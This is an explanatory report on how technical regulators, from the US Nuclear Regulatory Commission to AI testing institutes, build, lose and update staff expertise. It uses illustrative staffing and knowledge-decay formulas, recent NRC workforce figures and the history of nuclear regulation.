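# How Regulators Keep Their Technical Expertise Current, from Nuclear Reactors to AI Models

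## What a technical regulator must know, and why that knowledge goes out of date

A technical regulator is a public body that judges whether a technology is safe enough to build, sell or use. Aviation authorities do this for aircraft, medicines agencies for drugs and nuclear regulators for reactors. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies that test or regulate advanced AI models. All of them rely on staff who can understand a company's product, often from documents the company wrote. These staff learned their trade on the products of the time, which have since changed. *Technical currency* means how well a regulator's staff can judge the systems in use now.

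### What a reviewer does

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from metal-clad rods of uranium fuel. Bubbles form on the hot metal and break away, which removes heat very well. If the heat flow rises past a certain point, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, so the metal heats up sharply and the fuel can fail. Engineers call that point the critical heat flux and predict it with correlations, which are formulas fitted to laboratory measurements.

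A company that wants a licence claims that the hottest rod in its core will stay below that point. A reviewer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first works out exactly what the company is claiming. *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a section of the NRC's manual for reviewers, sets the standard as at least a 95 per cent probability, at a 95 per cent confidence level, that the hottest rod stays below that point, both in normal running and in the upsets that designers expect during a plant's life. The reviewer next decides what evidence would support such a claim. Here it would be measurements on similar bundles of rods at this core's pressures and flows, because a correlation is only trustworthy within the range where it has been tested. The reviewer then checks part of the evidence independently and looks for what the company left out.

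Finding omissions is the hardest part, as the "95/95" guarantee illustrates. One simple way to reach it is to run 59 independent tests and design for the worst result. The chance that all 59 results fall within the mildest 95 per cent of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, so an engineer can be just over 95 per cent confident that the worst result is at least as severe as 95 per cent of possible outcomes. If a company ran 80 tests and submitted only the 59 mildest, every number in its file would be true but the guarantee would be worthless. A reviewer who knows how test programmes run can catch this by asking for the laboratory's full log.

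Regulators check only part of what an applicant submits. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (2014) describes the staff's review as "an independent audit of the applicant's analysis", which means checking a sample. If a design resembles plants that the agency has already reviewed, the reviewer compares the two and spends most of the time on the differences. For a prototype, a new correlation or a new method of analysis, the staff also run their own computer calculations, rework the experimental data, or compare results across test programmes and check whether they are repeatable. This approach depends on the reviewer recognising what is new, but applicants who want a quick review have an incentive to describe their designs as familiar.

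### When the applicant knows more

Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one party knows more than the other. Some asymmetry is unavoidable in regulation because the developer built the system. A reviewer needs enough knowledge to carry out the steps above, not as much as the developer has, and each of those steps can fail.

Regulation of the Boeing 737 MAX failed at the first step, understanding the risk. The airliner's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) traces part of the regulatory failure to engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration who did not fully grasp the software's risks. The software was approved as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. The paper also lists limited resources and pressure from industry as causes,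 so ignorance is not the whole explanation, but it does explain why the later steps never happened, since regulators don't demand evidence about a part they believe is harmless.

AI regulators look most vulnerable in choosing the evidence. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's 2024 AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as leaving developers to select the evaluations and safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and to justify their choice. An official who does not know the state of the art has no grounds for objecting to that choice.

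Officials who cannot test a company's claims, spot omissions, or turn to another source end up deciding on the company's data alone. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, calls this *information capture*. A company can cause it by overwhelming officials with complex material or by sharing only a selection of what it has, without any bribery or bad faith on the regulator's side. The inability to check claims also weakens enforcement generally because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, companies comply more readily when they expect someone to notice violations.

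### Four kinds of knowledge

Technical expertise covers several things that go out of date at very different speeds. Nobody seems to have measured these speeds directly, but the dates in regulators' documents give a rough idea.

**The underlying discipline** goes out of date most slowly. For a reactor, this includes heat transfer and fluid mechanics. The 2007 edition of the NRC section on thermal design still refers reviewers to "classical fluid mechanics relationships" and to manufacturers' reports from 1968 to 1975. For AI, it is statistics and the basic theory of machine learning. Cross-entropy loss, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts the text that comes next, and that definition will still hold in twenty years.

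**Knowledge of the particular system** goes out of date more easily. The NRC first issued its review plan in 1975 and finished a complete revision in 2007, and throughout that time the plan covered only reactors cooled by ordinary water. The introduction it wrote for small modular reactors in 2014 also left out every design that uses another coolant. Someone who has spent a career studying boiling at the surface of fuel rods will find none in a reactor cooled by helium. This knowledge can stay useful for decades and then lose much of its value when a different design arrives.

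In AI, technical knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines rules from the period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a similar threshold at 10²⁶. By early 2025, developers were also getting large gains from "reasoning" models, which do more computing when they answer. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits but acknowledged that others disagreed. His point about the rules holds in either case, because an official who judged a model's abilities by the size of its training run would now miss the gains from this additional computing.

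**Knowledge of test methods** goes out of date along with knowledge of the technology being tested. The NRC says critical heat flux correlations are "continually being revised" as new data, fuel designs and calculation methods appear. Companies also simulate accidents by computer, and a reviewer who checked only the output would miss most of what can go wrong. The NRC has reviewers verify that the model is adequate for the accident in question and that either its uncertainty estimate is sound or its results are demonstrably conservative.

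Testing AI models poses a problem with no close parallel in reactors. A model that gives no help with a weapon may lack the ability, or its developer may have trained it to refuse, and a naive tester would mistake the refusal for inability. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. After an unprofitable first trial, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This single case proves little about agents in general, but it shows the risk of certifying an agent based on a test in one friendly setting.

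**Judgement about how organisations fail** is the hardest kind of knowledge to teach. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and operators, misled by their instruments and training, cut back the emergency cooling water while the core overheated. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Three Mile Island operators. The NRC added the accident's lessons to its review plan in 1981, and reviewers still look for instruments that give an "unambiguous indication" of poor cooling.

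The AI example comes from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it, and either to build in the oversight measures or to specify them for the customer. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as giving the customer no clear duty to put the specified measures into practice. An engineer reviewing the supplier's file will find a stop button, but someone who has investigated accidents will ask who is there to press it at three in the morning. That question is as useful now as it was in 1979, and it applies across industries.

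### What technical currency is not

A larger staff is a poor substitute for up-to-date technical knowledge. An agency can double its staff and still have nobody who understands a crucial new component.

Credentials are better evidence, but a doctorate only shows what someone knew when they finished it. Reuel and colleagues cite US figures in which fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65 per cent into private companies. Those figures come from a 2017 publication and don't measure how well the few who joined government kept up afterwards.

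General AI literacy is different from the technical knowledge a regulator needs. Von Knebel opens his brief with the finding that most public-sector professionals see a lack of skills as an obstacle to implementing AI. That finding is about using AI in offices. A civil servant can be excellent at that and still not know whether a developer's test of its newest model supports the developer's conclusion.

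### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the idea that technology changes faster than the institutions that oversee it. The usual reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert and subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. Its central complaint is that law falls behind because legislatures, agencies and courts move slowly while technology accelerates, which leaves some products under obsolete rules and others under none.

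The EU AI Act fits this description fairly well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that this was before AI agents came into wide use. Lawmakers have since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late.

Slow rules and outdated staff are separate problems. Legislators can write a rule that others may update, and Caputo credits the EU with doing so because the Act makes the Commission responsible for keeping its criteria for systemic risk in line with the technology. But this flexibility shifts the burden from the legislature to the agency's staff, who can notice when an update is due and know what to change only if their own knowledge is up to date.

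### Four bodies and their powers

The **NRC** licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Its *Governing Legislation* page traces it to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* subchapter makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a licence. Under the Code's *Revocation of licenses* section, the NRC can revoke a licence for reasons such as a material false statement in the application. The Code also allows the NRC to enter a plant and run it in cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety.

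**CAISSI** is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, while still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

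The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, does safety research and shares its findings with other governments and researchers. It works with developers by agreement and has no power to license models.

The **AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can request under Article 93 that they restrict, withdraw or recall one, and it can fine developers that do not comply.

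The NRC can block a reactor before it starts operating, the AI Office can act against a model already on the market, and CAISI and UK AISI can do neither. Up-to-date expertise arguably matters more to these two testing bodies, because developers are free to stop cooperating and will continue only while they learn something useful from the tests.

### Build the expertise or supervise it

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a government should do. Reuel and colleagues want much more technical expertise inside public institutions, to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce them. They argue that, as described above, officials who cannot judge a claim themselves will take someone else's word for it, and the people with the most to say usually work for the industry. Von Knebel adds that outside help can make an agency more dependent on outsiders if it never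 absorbs what it learns.

The opposing view is that government cannot keep up with AI. The people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, which pay far higher salaries, and the systems will have changed by the time an agency has hired and trained a team. On this view, private specialists should do the technical work and the state should supervise them. US policy leans this way. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that leading developers have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards.

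Few people hold either view without qualification. Reuel and her co-authors also want independent auditors, though they found in 2024 that there were too few of them, and von Knebel calls the choice between isolation and dependence a false one. The camps disagree about whether supervising an auditor takes much less knowledge than supervising a developer. For the kinds of knowledge that age slowly, it probably does. A small permanent staff with good statistics and a feel for how organisations go wrong could ask an auditor whether anyone had dropped inconvenient test runs, and could assess the answer. But the staff would need much of the fast-ageing knowledge that the government had hoped to leave to others in order to judge whether the auditor had chosen the right tests for a model released last month.

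## How a regulator's expertise grows and shrinks: a simple calculation

A regulator loses expertise in two ways: people leave, and the knowledge of those who stay goes out of date. Personnel records show only the departures. Two short formulas let us compare these losses. We devised them for this report as an illustration, not as an established model, and the values in the examples are assumptions unless the text names a source.

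### Counting the staff

Let S be the number of staff who may review or inspect without supervision. The agency hires h people a year, a share q of them eventually qualify, and a share a of the qualified staff leaves each year, which is the exit rate. Recruits need T years to qualify, so the people who join the qualified staff today started work T years ago. The yearly change in S is therefore

dS/dt = q·h(t − T) − a·S

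If hiring and exits stay the same for long enough, arrivals match departures and the staff settles at a steady level:

S* = qh/a

Suppose an agency hires 40 people a year, 80 per cent of them qualify as reviewers, and 8 per cent of qualified reviewers leave each year. The agency gains 32 reviewers a year. Once it has 400, it also loses 32 a year, so the number levels off there. If the exit rate doubles to 16 per cent, the same hiring supports only 200.

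The delay matters most after a sudden loss. Suppose 100 of the 400 leave in one month and T is 18 months. The agency would still be 89 short 18 months later, even though people already in training keep qualifying at the usual rate and a smaller staff loses fewer people. To close the gap by then, it would have to hire about 111 extra recruits on the day of the loss, nearly three years' normal intake. If it kept hiring 40 a year, it would take almost nine years to recover half the loss.

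Eighteen months is a realistic value for the NRC, since its entry-level training programme lasts that long, though some posts will need more or less. Jennifer Golder, who runs the agency's personnel office, told the commissioners in the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025) that hiring took an average of 137 days in 2024, against a federal target of 80. An NRC manager who replaces a departing reviewer with a trainee can therefore expect to wait nearly two years for the trainee to finish the programme.

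### The NRC in fiscal 2026

The NRC hired 72 people and lost 357 from October 2025 to June 2026, the first nine months of the US government's fiscal year 2026, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026. From April to June, it hired 55 and lost 68. The NRC's *Status Report* for January to March and its *Status Report* for April to September 2025 cover the earlier periods.

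| Period | Hired | Lost | Staff counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 117 | 290 | Permanent |
| October to December 2025 | 7 | 116 | Permanent and temporary |
| January to March 2026 | 10 | 173 | Permanent and temporary |
| April to June 2026 | 55 | 68 | Permanent and temporary |

Hiring had almost caught up with losses by the summer, probably because the 55 recruits included student interns. The agency began to count temporary staff in these figures in fiscal 2026, and about 50 interns had started work by the end of May. If so, the NRC hired hardly any permanent staff in that quarter, and many of the interns will count as losses when they return to university. The fall in departures from 173 to 68 is better news, and the interns can't explain it. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), Golder said that another 56 people,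 including the new class of trainees, had accepted or were returning to permanent jobs but had not yet started.

Calculating an exit rate requires a *headcount*, the number of people an agency employs on a given date. In *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the NRC's net loss from July 2024 to June 2026 at about 500 people. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article about the audit, gives the headcounts as 2,957 at the start and 2,477 at the end. According to the NRC's own figures, new hires did not outnumber departures for April to June as a whole. The article reports that they did again by the spring, which may be true for a single month.

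Working back from 2,477 gives the NRC an average of about 2,620 employees over the nine months. Its 357 losses equal 476 a year, an exit rate of about 18 per cent. The 68 losses from April to June give a rate of about 11 per cent. A headcount includes everyone, qualified or not, so q is set to 1. By the formula, the agency would eventually settle at about 530 people at the nine-month pace of hiring and exits, and at about 2,000 at the April-to-June pace. Neither figure is a forecast. The nine-month pace was unlikely to last, because a hiring freeze ran until January 2026 and a resignation scheme added departures up to the end of December. The April-to-June pace depends on counting interns as recruits.

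A more useful calculation is how many people the NRC must hire to stay the same size. GAO put the exit rate at 7.6 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 12.4 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. To keep 2,477 people, the NRC would need about 188 recruits a year at the lower rate and 307 at the higher one. It hired 117 permanent staff in fiscal 2025. In June 2025, the NRC projected a lower exit rate for that fiscal year, 10.8 per cent, possibly because it was then counting only permanent staff. Even at that rate, it would need about 268 recruits.

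*Full-time equivalents* (FTEs) measure the amount of work an agency pays for. One FTE is one person working full time for a year. Two people who each work half-time for the year also make one FTE, as do two full-time workers if one leaves at the end of March and the other starts the next day. The NRC's report compares the 1,789.6 FTEs used by late June with a full-year budget of 2,802 and lists a gap of 1,012.4. Most of that gap reflects the three months left in the fiscal year. The NRC projected 2,452.6 FTEs for the full year, about 349 below budget.

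Neither measure gives S, the number of qualified reviewers. The NRC employs lawyers, accountants and computer staff as well as engineers, and its engineers can't all review the same things. Golder told the commissioners in May 2026 that, two years earlier, the agency had no central way to tell who had completed a given technical qualification. It has since brought the records together, so a future audit could apply the formula to qualified reviewers alone.

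### What each person knows

Now let K be the share of the knowledge needed to judge today's systems that an average reviewer has, from 0 to 1. Reviewers pick up what they are missing at a rate L, and what they already know stops being useful at a rate d:

dK/dt = L(1 − K) − d·K

The *half-life* of knowledge is the time in which half of what someone knows stops applying to current systems. A half-life fixes d, because d = ln 2 / half-life, and ln 2 is about 0.69. K then settles where learning and loss balance:

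K* = L/(L + d)

With an L of 0.7 a year, a reviewer would learn half of what they were missing in about a year if the technology did not change. The table compares a field where knowledge has a half-life of ten years with one where the half-life is one year.

| | Ten-year half-life | One-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss, d | 0.069 | 0.69 |
| Steady K with L at 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Steady K with L at 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
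| L needed to keep K at 0.9 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| Knowledge still useful after two years without learning | 87% | 25% |

A reviewer who studies equally hard in either field knows nine-tenths of what the job requires in the slow field and half of it in the fast one. Keeping K at 0.9 always takes an L of 9d, so the fast field demands ten times as much learning. In the slow field, a reviewer has to be able to learn half of what they are missing in about thirteen months. In the fast field, they have to do it in under six weeks, again and again, while also reviewing applications, and few people could keep that up.

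Staff losses can also reduce learning, because if applications keep coming, the remaining staff have less time to read, attend conferences or run their own calculations. Halving L lowers K by about 8 percentage points in the slow field and 17 in the fast one. Cancelling training to clear a backlog is therefore a small risk when reactors resemble the existing ones, but a much larger risk when the technology changes every year.

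Turnover raises average knowledge if newcomers know more than the people they replace. If a share r of the staff changes each year and newcomers arrive with knowledge K₀, the steady level becomes (L + rK₀)/(L + d + r). Suppose a fifth of the staff changes each year. In the slow field, graduates who arrive knowing half of what they need lower the average from 0.91 to 0.83. In the fast field, recruits straight from an AI company, with a K₀ of 0.9, raise it from 0.50 to 0.55. The gain is small because once recruits leave the company, their knowledge goes out of date as quickly as everyone else's.

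### How quickly AI tests date

The one-year half-life is an assumption, but the lifetimes of AI tests give some indirect evidence about it.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. About 14 months after the test's release, Epoch declared it *saturated*, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, but the corrections don't account for such a large rise.

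METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks at the end of January and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. By early May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a model had reached the limit of the revised set in a little over three months.

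An official who learned in mid-2025 which tests separated strong models from weak ones would have had to relearn much of it by late 2026. For that kind of knowledge, a half-life of a year looks about right, and may even be too long. But people design such tests to be at the edge of what models can do, so the tests go out of date quickly when models improve quickly. A saturated test also remains good evidence that a model has an ability, though it can no longer measure how much further that ability goes.

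The official's other knowledge also stays useful after the test becomes outdated. Epoch's update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and finding such errors requires knowledge of mathematics, which goes out of date slowly. If 60 per cent of what an AI evaluator needs to know has a ten-year half-life and 40 per cent has a one-year half-life, an L of 0.7 for both gives an overall K of about 0.75. The 60/40 split is a guess, but a mix of half-lives is closer to the truth than a single half-life for everything.

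### Teams, written records and senior specialists

Multiplying S by K gives a rough total of an agency's expertise, but the product can be badly misleading because two half-informed reviewers count the same as one fully informed reviewer. A team's ability depends on whether its members know different things. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 97 per cent of the time. If all five took the same course and have the same blind spot, the figure stays at 50 per cent. The formulas give the same result for both teams, and an agency that trains everyone the same way may end up with the worse one.

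They also leave out written records. A departing engineer's calculations stay in the files, and a successor who can find them doesn't have to start from nothing. The NRC hopes AI tools will help it get more out of its files. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* that she wanted newer employees to be able to draw on decades of institutional knowledge. Records help most where knowledge goes out of date slowly, and a guide to testing the AI models of early 2025 is already mostly out of date. Records also contain only what someone thought to write down, which rarely includes an experienced reviewer's doubts about a particular supplier.

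The staff formula's most serious omission is experience, because it counts a new recruit the same as a senior expert. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, the NRC lost 510 permanent staff, about two-thirds of them to retirement, and gained 59. Golder said that the loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners, told senators in May 2026 that the losses included many senior executives and subject experts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes him as adding that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Crowell was arguing for more staff at a budget hearing, but the agency's retirement figures support him.

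The harm from such a loss depends on how many people share the specialty. In mid-2026 the NRC was reviewing a report by the reactor company X-energy on the graphite parts of its reactor core. If an agency had only two people who could judge graphite and both retired, its headcount would barely change, but it would need outside help to review that report. Two retirements from a large group of specialists in water-cooled reactors would do far less harm. To make serious use of the staff formula, an agency would have to apply it to each specialty separately, and for the smallest groups a list of names would work better.

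### Turnover and performance

If turnover drains expertise, agencies with more of it should perform worse. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly outside safety regulation.

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), used personnel records of US federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to study who leaves after a presidential election. Senior career staff left at higher rates, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The study doesn't measure the quality of the agencies' work, but it gives a reason to doubt the assumption of a constant exit rate, because departures come in waves, particularly among senior staff.

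Better evidence on performance comes from Brazilian towns, where a new party in the mayor's office often replaces municipal staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the governing party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. These towns should be otherwise alike, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Where the party changed, more school staff were new and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no effect. The harm is small, and replacing staff may not account for all of it, because a change of party may disrupt schools in other ways.

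Some turnover may even help. In *Employee Turnover and Organizational Performance* (2008), Meier and Hicklin followed several hundred Texas school districts over nine years. Higher teacher turnover went with lower pass rates on the state's main exams, but some turnover went with better results for college-bound pupils, which Meier and Hicklin treat as harder to achieve. Both findings are correlations, and good districts may differ from bad ones in ways the data don't capture. Still, the second fits the idea that newcomers bring knowledge an organisation lacks.

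Government contracting is closer to a regulator's work because officials there also have to judge what a company tells them. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues combined data on US federal contracts with measures of each office's competence. To isolate the effect of competence, they used employee deaths, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations, and cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the difference. The role of cooperation is another reason not to treat an office's expertise as the sum of what each employee knows.

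In the nuclear field, the evidence comes from audits. GAO reported in 2024 that understaffing and poor workforce management at the Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents, according to *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025. An audit can trace a particular delay to an empty post, but it doesn't estimate how much performance falls for each person lost.

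The NRC's recent record seems to suggest the opposite. Freedom Bunker notes that the agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, after estimating 36 months for the same permit when it had more staff. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews, and NRC officials expected new working methods to save about 300 full-time positions. But the agency changed its procedures and deadlines while it was losing staff, and GAO considered it too soon to assess whether the new methods had made up for the losses. A faster review may mean that staff have dropped needless work or that they are checking less, and the approval date alone doesn't show which.

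## How nuclear regulators gained and lost technical staff

The NRC has had too few technical staff in some decades and more than it could use in others, for varying reasons. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's regulator had the more basic problem of never having built up much expertise of its own.

### From the Atomic Energy Commission to Three Mile Island

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian reactors in the United States. Utilities ordered so many reactors in the 1960s that the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while the staff handling it grew by half, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reform from a non-profit that promotes energy innovation. The average time to get a construction permit rose from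 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, partly because of the staff shortage and partly because opponents were contesting more permits at hearings.

The AEC sometimes overruled its own experts. In 1956, its advisory committee on reactor safety said it had too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The AEC, whose chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, granted the permit anyway. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

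Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory staff, who brought some of their attitudes with them. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

The accident changed what the NRC's staff needed to know. Utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so the agency's main work became overseeing running plants. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data. Learning to do this work well took much longer. In 1982, social scientists hired by the NRC found that staff judged plants subjectively and without adequate training. In 1995, the agency's inspector general found that inspectors were supposed to concentrate on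 the most serious safety issues but "lacked a clear concept of how to do this".

In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk. In response, the agency spent two years developing the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades each problem by its importance to safety, and tested it at eight reactors before bringing it into use in 2000. Longstreth and colleagues note that the industry praised it, as did a former safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often criticised the NRC. Outside pressure had improved the regulator, but the staff also had time to develop and test the new process.

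### Hiring for reactors that never came

The NRC had 2,928 employees in September 2002. Within a few years, rising energy prices and new federal subsidies had persuaded utilities to plan reactors again. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2007), the agency expected applications for 29 new reactors, the first since Three Mile Island. It also expected the share of staff eligible to retire to rise from 16 per cent to 33 per cent by 2010. To replace the people who left and grow to nearly 4,000, it had to hire 300 to 400 people a year.

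The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired 371 people in fiscal 2006. About half replaced staff who had left, and 54 per cent of the hires joined at mid-level, many from the nuclear industry, so they needed less training than graduates. That year the NRC closed about 55 gaps in critical skills, identified 115 new ones and had yet to close 76 older ones. Managers told the Government Accountability Office that most recruits needed one to several years of training and experience to do their jobs fully.

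The rapid hiring left the NRC with staff who had less experience at the agency but were no younger on average. Between 2002 and 2006, the share of employees with five years or less at the NRC rose from 26 to 39 per cent, and the share with 11 to 20 years fell from 36 to 24 per cent, while the average age stayed close to 48. An engineer with twenty years at a power plant knew reactors but still had to learn how to review them as a regulator.

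Much of the existing staff's knowledge remained useful because the new designs were also cooled by water. NRC managers judged that most skills would carry over and named only a few new ones they needed, such as hydrology and reactor physics. They planned to give about a third of the review work to contractors. A second GAO review, later in 2007, found that the agency had still not filled some critical posts and had not fully worked out which reviews to prioritize if there were too many.

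By 2010, the NRC had largely succeeded in hiring for the workload it expected, with more than 4,000 employees and applications for 28 reactors. Then the recession cut demand for electricity, shale gas made it cheap to generate, and the Fukushima accident revived public fears. Utilities completed only two of the reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the workload the NRC had hired for disappeared.

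### Project Aim and the lost list of skills

The NRC began to shrink in 2014 under a programme called Project Aim. Its staff fell by about 600 from a peak of around 4,000, according to FEDweek's summary of a 2017 GAO audit. The GAO praised parts of the programme, including training employees to do more than one kind of work. But it warned that the NRC could end up cutting staff when it needed more people with particular skills, Government Executive (2017) reported.

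One reason for the warning was that the agency had no systematic record of what its employees could do. It had seemed to have one in 2006, when, according to GAO's 2007 report, over 80 per cent of employees updated their entries in a skills database developed in 2002. The NRC responded to the 2017 audit with a new planning process, which it first tried in three offices. By August 2021, it was forecasting its workload and missing skills five years ahead, according to GAO's follow-up. At the NRC's June 2025 staffing briefing, officials described at least the agency's third attempt since 2002 to track what its staff could do, a system still under development that would give every employee a profile of qualifications and experience.

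The warning proved right. GAO reported in July 2023 that full-time-equivalent staffing for licensing new reactors had fallen by an average of 16 per cent a year between fiscal 2016 and 2021. At that rate, about 42 per cent of the original staffing would remain after five years. The agency had made its deepest cuts where little work remained, which was sensible at the time but left few people to review the next generation of designs.

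### From analogue to digital controls

While its workforce grew and shrank, the NRC also struggled with a change in existing plants, whose owners wanted to replace analogue control equipment with computers. Reviewers trained on physical equipment had to learn to assess software, which is closer to judging AI than anything else nuclear regulators have had to learn.

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if a reading passes a limit. Older plants did this with analogue circuits. An engineer could trace a signal through the circuit, and if the circuit worked at two nearby pressures, it would almost certainly work at the pressures in between. Software, by contrast, can handle millions of inputs correctly and fail on the next one, and nobody can test every combination.

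Designers guard against the failure of one circuit by adding copies. For example, if a plant has four channels, any two of which can shut down the reactor, the system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing the system is about 4 × 0.001³, or four in a billion. But if all four channels run the same software, and one in every hundred channel failures comes from an error that disables them all, the chance rises to about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 2,500 times higher. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a *common-cause failure*. These figures are only illustrative, and real reviewers had difficulty because nobody had a reliable way to estimate what share of failures would disable every channel.

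Reviewers therefore had to judge how a supplier had specified, written and checked its software, and whether the plant had a backup different enough to keep working despite an error in that software. This work called for software engineers, but the NRC's specialists had trained on analogue equipment. In 1993, the commissioners settled part of the problem with a policy that required applicants to assume a common-cause software failure could happen and show that the plant would cope. The method for this analysis came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, outside the agency.

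The NRC also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, for advice. The council committee's report, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), examined six technical issues, such as software quality and common-cause failure. It also examined the NRC's practice of reviewing digital upgrades case by case and the adequacy of the agency's staff, training and research. The committee supported the policy on common-cause failure. It recommended that the NRC give high priority to a general framework for reviewing upgrades, define minimum and continuing training for existing staff and recruits, and pay particular attention to expertise in software quality. It also recommended a research plan that covered more than immediate needs.

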